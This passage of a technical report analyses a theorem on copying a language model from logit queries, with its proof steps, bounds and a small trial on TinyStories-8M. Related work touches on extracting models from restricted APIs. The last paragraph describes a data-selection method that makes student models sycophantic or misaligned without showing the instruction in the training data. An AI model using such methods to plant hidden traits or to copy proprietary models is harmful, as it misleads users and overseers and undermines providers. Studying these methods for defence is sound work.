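Trained models have this property only approximately, so the theorem assumes only an approximate version. For each cutting point, there must be a table of rank d whose entries differ from the true logits by at most ε on average. The average is over prefixes and continuations that the model generates independently of each other, each ending in a uniformly random token. For example, if the model generates a story and a recipe, one entry in the average is the logit of a random token following the first ten tokens of the story, another random token, and tokens 12 to 15 of the recipe.

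The 2024 proof requires any departure from low rank to be small after every prefix. The second proof allows departures of any size on text that rarely comes up in such splices. It also requires the low-rank table to factor into vectors of length at most some number α. This condition is mild because the resources the algorithm needs depend on α only through its logarithm.

### The logit oracle

The copier submits a prefix to the oracle and receives the log-probability of every possible next token. This is much more informative than a sample. A token with probability 10^−12 appears about once in a trillion samples, but the oracle returns its log-probability, −27.6, in one query. The copier can also use the oracle to generate random strings by drawing each token from the probabilities it receives.

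Access to queries of this kind is harder to get than Golowich and colleagues suggest. They say that many commercial interfaces support such queries, but major providers have withdrawn the ones that let outsiders reconstruct full logits.

The theorem still holds if the oracle's answers contain small errors, so a copier could estimate the logits from samples if no token were too rare. If every centred logit lies between −λ and λ, each token has probability at least e^(−2λ)/O, and the number of samples needed for each estimate grows in proportion to e^(2λ). For λ = 10, e^(2λ) is nearly 500 million. Some interfaces let the user raise the temperature, the number that divides all the logits before the model draws a token. At a high enough temperature, rare tokens become common, and the extra work is only polynomial.

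Whether ordinary samples are enough without this help is an open problem. An algorithm that succeeded with extremely high accuracy would also learn thresholds of sparse polynomials, a class of yes-or-no functions for which Golowich and colleagues know of no efficient learning method that uses only queries.

### A hidden vector that each token updates

Low logit rank has an equivalent description as a simple machine for writing text. The machine keeps a vector x of d numbers. At each step t, it does the following:

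```
logits for the next token  =  B_t · x
draw a token o from softmax(logits)
new x  =  A_{o,t} · x
```

The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The matrix B_t does not depend on the text so far, while A_{o,t} depends on the token just written. In 2017, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a version that uses the same matrices at every step, called an input switched affine network. They designed it to be easy to interpret, and it wrote fairly coherent text at small scales.

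In their earlier paper on logit tables, Golowich and colleagues prove that a model can take this form with d numbers exactly when its logit rank is at most d. One half of the proof shows that a model of this form has rank at most d. Let x_h be the model's vector after a prefix h. Each further token multiplies the vector by a matrix, so the logits after hf are x_h multiplied by a matrix that depends only on f. Every row of the table is therefore the same linear function of d numbers, and the rank can't exceed d. Centring the logits matters here because subtracting an average is a linear operation, while subtracting the usual normalising constant isn't.

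The other half starts from a low-rank table. Choose prefixes whose rows span it, and let the vector hold the coefficients α_h of the current text x. Adding a token o to the text selects the columns whose continuations begin with o, so

row(xo) = Σ_h α_h · row(ho)

with the same coefficients as before. Rewriting the rows of the extensions ho in terms of the next spanning prefixes takes one fixed matrix for each token.

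Unlike the 2024 update, this update doesn't need reweighting by Bayes' rule. It also can't produce negative probabilities, because the softmax turns any list of real numbers into valid probabilities.

Random strings are not enough to learn even this simple machine, because it can generate noisy parity with a single number that changes sign whenever a 1 lands on a secret position. Golowich and colleagues therefore used logit queries in their earlier paper, and proved that these are enough to copy any model of exact logit rank d. Their copy is also a machine of this form. The December theorem extends the result to approximate logit rank, and its copy need not have low logit rank.

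### Collecting test continuations

A row of the logit table is too long to write down. Liu and Moitra shortened their rows by sampling continuations, but samples can miss differences between logits that matter later. Suppose two tokens have logits of 100 and 0 after one prefix, and 100 and 50 after another. The model outputs the first token almost every time in both cases, since even a logit of 50 gives the second token a probability of only 2 × 10^−22. But a combination of rows might multiply both rows by 0.01. The logits would then be (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the second token would have probability 0.27 after the first prefix and 0.38 after the second.

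The copier can't know in advance which combinations it will need, so the new algorithm collects continuations as they prove necessary. For each length, it keeps a list of test continuations and looks up the logit of each one's last token. It then repeats this loop:

1. For each length, draw many random prefixes from the target. Look up their logits on the test continuations, and on every token followed by a test continuation for the next length. Choose a barycentric spanner of the resulting vectors.
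2. Draw fresh strings from the target. For each string, find coefficients at every position such that neighbouring positions agree on the test continuations.
3. Check whether they also agree on continuations that are not on the lists, made from later parts of the same string with any final token.
4. If some continuation exposes a mismatch, add it to the list for that length and go back to step 1. If none does, stop and store the prefixes and their logits.

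The new algorithm keeps the barycentric spanner from 2024 and the swap algorithm that finds it. It skips the step that removed noise from the vectors, so it can store as many prefixes as each vector has entries, which is usually more than the logit rank. But the spanner then represents the sampled vectors exactly, including any noise in them.

Steps 3 and 4 bring back the counterexample search from Angluin's L\* and the exact-probability algorithm of Kakade and colleagues, and the search ends for a similar reason.

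If the logit rank is exactly d, each continuation f has a vector ψ(f) of d numbers, and the mismatch at f is the dot product of ψ(f) with some vector v that depends on the coefficients. Step 2 makes this product zero for every continuation on the list. Any continuation with a nonzero mismatch must then have a vector outside the span of the listed ones. Each such continuation joins the list, so this can happen at most d times. For example, if d = 2, the only listed vector is (1, 0), and v = (0, 2), the product is zero even though v is not. A continuation with vector (0.5, 1) has a mismatch of 2, so it joins the list. Only v = 0 gives a zero product with both listed vectors, so coefficients that satisfy both conditions have no mismatch at any continuation.

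With small errors in the logits, a vector can lie slightly outside the span without adding anything useful. The elliptical potential lemma, a standard tool from research on sequential decisions, handles this case. Start with a small multiple of the d × d identity matrix and add ψ(f)ψ(f)ᵀ for each listed continuation to get a matrix M. The determinant of M measures how thoroughly the list covers all d dimensions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

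(v · ψ(f))² ≤ (vᵀMv) · (ψ(f)ᵀM⁻¹ψ(f))

The first factor on the right is small because v is nearly perpendicular to every listed vector, so a large mismatch means the second factor must be large. Adding f to the list multiplies the determinant by one plus this second factor, and the algorithm's threshold for a mismatch is high enough that the determinant at least doubles. The vectors have bounded length, which limits how many times the determinant can double. Each list therefore gains at most about d continuations, times a logarithmic factor, much as the limit on volume stops the swap algorithm.

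### Linear programming in place of the KL projection

Coefficients can still grow from token to token. Liu and Moitra's KL projection prevented this, but their argument relied on the set of allowed rows being convex.

The corresponding set for logits generally isn't convex. For example, suppose there is one stored prefix, with logits (1, 0, −1), and its coefficient can be anything from −2 to 2. A coefficient of 2 gives probabilities of about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02), and −2 gives the reverse. Their midpoint is about (0.44, 0.12, 0.44). Only a coefficient of 0 makes the first and last probabilities equal, but it gives every token a probability of one third, so the midpoint is not in the set. Without convexity, the projection's guarantee no longer holds, and Golowich and colleagues see no efficient way to compute the projection.

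Their replacement solves for the coefficients at all positions together. Suppose the copy has written x₁ … x_t, and let α⁽ˢ⁾ be the coefficients that describe its first s tokens. The copy looks for values that satisfy these conditions:

- The empty string has a coefficient of 1.
- All coefficients are between −2 and 2.
- For every s from 1 to t and every test continuation f for that length, Σ_h α_h⁽ˢ⁾ · L(h, f) = Σ_g α_g⁽ˢ⁻¹⁾ · L(g x_s, f).

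In the last condition, h runs over the stored prefixes of length s and g over those of length s − 1. This condition requires the description of the first s tokens to agree with the description of the first s − 1 tokens followed by x_s. All the conditions are linear equations or inequalities, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

For almost every text the target would write, a solution exists because the spanner represents each prefix of the text with coefficients of at most 2, and these coefficients satisfy every condition. If the copy fixed its coefficients one position at a time, it could choose values that satisfy the conditions at position s but leave no valid choice at position s + 1. The joint program lets the copy revise earlier coefficients as the text grows.

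The errors then add up instead of multiplying. Adding a token only selects columns of the current combination, which doesn't magnify its error. Switching to the next set of stored prefixes adds an error that, averaged over the target's texts, is at most the mismatch threshold θ. After t tokens the logits are off by about tθ, and over a string of T tokens the total variation distance grows in proportion to T²θ. With θ = 10^−6 and 100 tokens, that is about 0.01.

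To write each token, the copy solves the program for the text so far, computes the logit Σ_h α_h⁽ᵗ⁾ · L(h, o) of every token o, and samples a token from the softmax of these logits. The program grows with every token, whereas the 2024 projection found coefficients only for the current position. If the program has no solution, which is rare, the copy stops before finishing the string. The theorem's error includes these cases.

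### The guarantee and its distance from practice

Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the theorem requires

ε ≤ η⁹ / (T³¹ · d^9.5 · O⁴)

where ε is the average logit error defined above. Given this, the algorithm produces a copy within η of the target in total variation distance, with any chosen probability of success below 1. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial.

This theorem gives an explicit growth rate for the number of queries, T¹³ · d⁴ · O⁴/η⁴, although its proof yields O rather than O⁴. For the small model in the earlier example, with O = 50, T = 20, η = 0.1 and a logit rank of 10, the expression gives about 4 × 10^26 queries with O, or 5 × 10^31 with O⁴. Constants and logarithms would raise both numbers, and since α may be as large as O^T, its logarithm can add further powers of T. Both numbers are still far smaller than the more than 10^56,000 samples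 that the 2024 proof allowed for a single next-token estimate, though the two counts aren't directly comparable because each query here returns a full set of log-probabilities.

The high powers in the condition on ε come from how the algorithm makes its queries. Every text it submits joins two strings sampled independently from the target, with a free choice of token at the join. The algorithm therefore avoids the extremely unlikely prefixes that the 2024 algorithm may query, so closeness on average is enough.

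But the algorithm uses N strings, and the logits have to be close to low rank on all N² splices at once, for every cutting point and every choice of token. This requirement introduces a factor of N² · T² · O² into the proof. Since N grows as T¹³ · d⁴ · O/η⁴, N² alone contributes T²⁶ and d⁸. The remaining T³ and d^1.5 come from the accuracy the algorithm needs in each logit.

For the small model, ε would have to be below about 2 × 10^−66. Storing more prefixes doesn't help a real model meet this condition. At the rate measured in OLMo2-1b, a tenfold increase in rank reduces the error by about 21% but makes the permitted error about three billion times smaller. If the measured trend continues, no rank is large enough for the guarantee to apply.

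Golowich and colleagues ask whether a better algorithm could remove the dependence on d. In the special case of functions of random bits that are close to a sum of d parities, the Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm of 1991 learns from queries with a final error that doesn't grow with d. The December theorem implies only a weaker version of that result. According to the paper, the dependence on T and O can't be removed completely.

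### The trial on TinyStories-8M

Golowich and colleagues also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a network with about 8 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The copy had rank 4,000. Given the prompt "Once upon a time", the copy wrote about a baby bear who "was very upset, but he still soundly looked down the newspaper". Another story began with "a big house, where a family lived in the house" and continued "One day was a little girl".

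The paper calls these stories readable, which is fair for text of this length. But it doesn't explain what was simplified or measure how close the copy is to the original. So the trial shows that a method derived from the proof can run and produce recognisable English, but it doesn't test the guarantee. The paper also doesn't compare the copy with a cruder one, such as a model that predicts each word from the previous two or three, which might also produce readable sentences.

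The trial doesn't show compression either. A model of rank 4,000, written as a machine with a hidden vector, could need 16 million numbers for a single token's update matrix, about twice the number of parameters in the whole network.

### The two results compared

| | Liu and Moitra | Golowich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | One sampled continuation of any submitted prefix | Log-probabilities of all next tokens after any submitted prefix |
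| Assumption | Probability tables of rank S, with tiny departures allowed after each prefix | Logit tables close to rank d on average |
| Guarantee | Total variation distance at most η at polynomial cost, exponents not stated | Total variation distance at most η at polynomial cost, exponents stated |
| Evidence from running code | None reported | Two short samples from a simplified version |

Neither theorem implies the other, even if we ignore that they assume different access to the model. The weather model from the start of the report has rank 2, but it gives some tokens probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. The two-state model of part one has no zeros, but its exact logit rank grows with the length of the strings, because the logarithm of a weighted sum is not the weighted sum of the logarithms. Conversely, a model that repeats strings can have a low logit rank and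 an extremely high rank.

### Related work in 2026

The theorem needs the logits of all O tokens, and an interface that reveals only those of the few most likely tokens doesn't provide them. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) studies extraction under that restriction and cites both papers on logit rank.

Other researchers also use queries, but try to recover the network's weights. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to learn attention, the mechanism that lets transformers use earlier parts of their input. The paper describes its setting as "somewhat simplified" and without immediate implications, though the researchers hope their work will help providers find weak points in their interfaces.

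The linear structure of logits can also be used to choose training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) attributes one such method, Logit-Linear Selection, to Aden-Ali and colleagues. The method starts with prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected answer, and with a chosen instruction, such as one to flatter the user. For each pair of answers, it measures how much the instruction raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It keeps the pairs with the largest increases and leaves the instruction out of the training data. In the paper's experiments, every student model became more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on the trait the instruction targeted, when trained on the selected pairs than when trained on a random subset. The effect also occurred in student models different from the one that scored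 the pairs.
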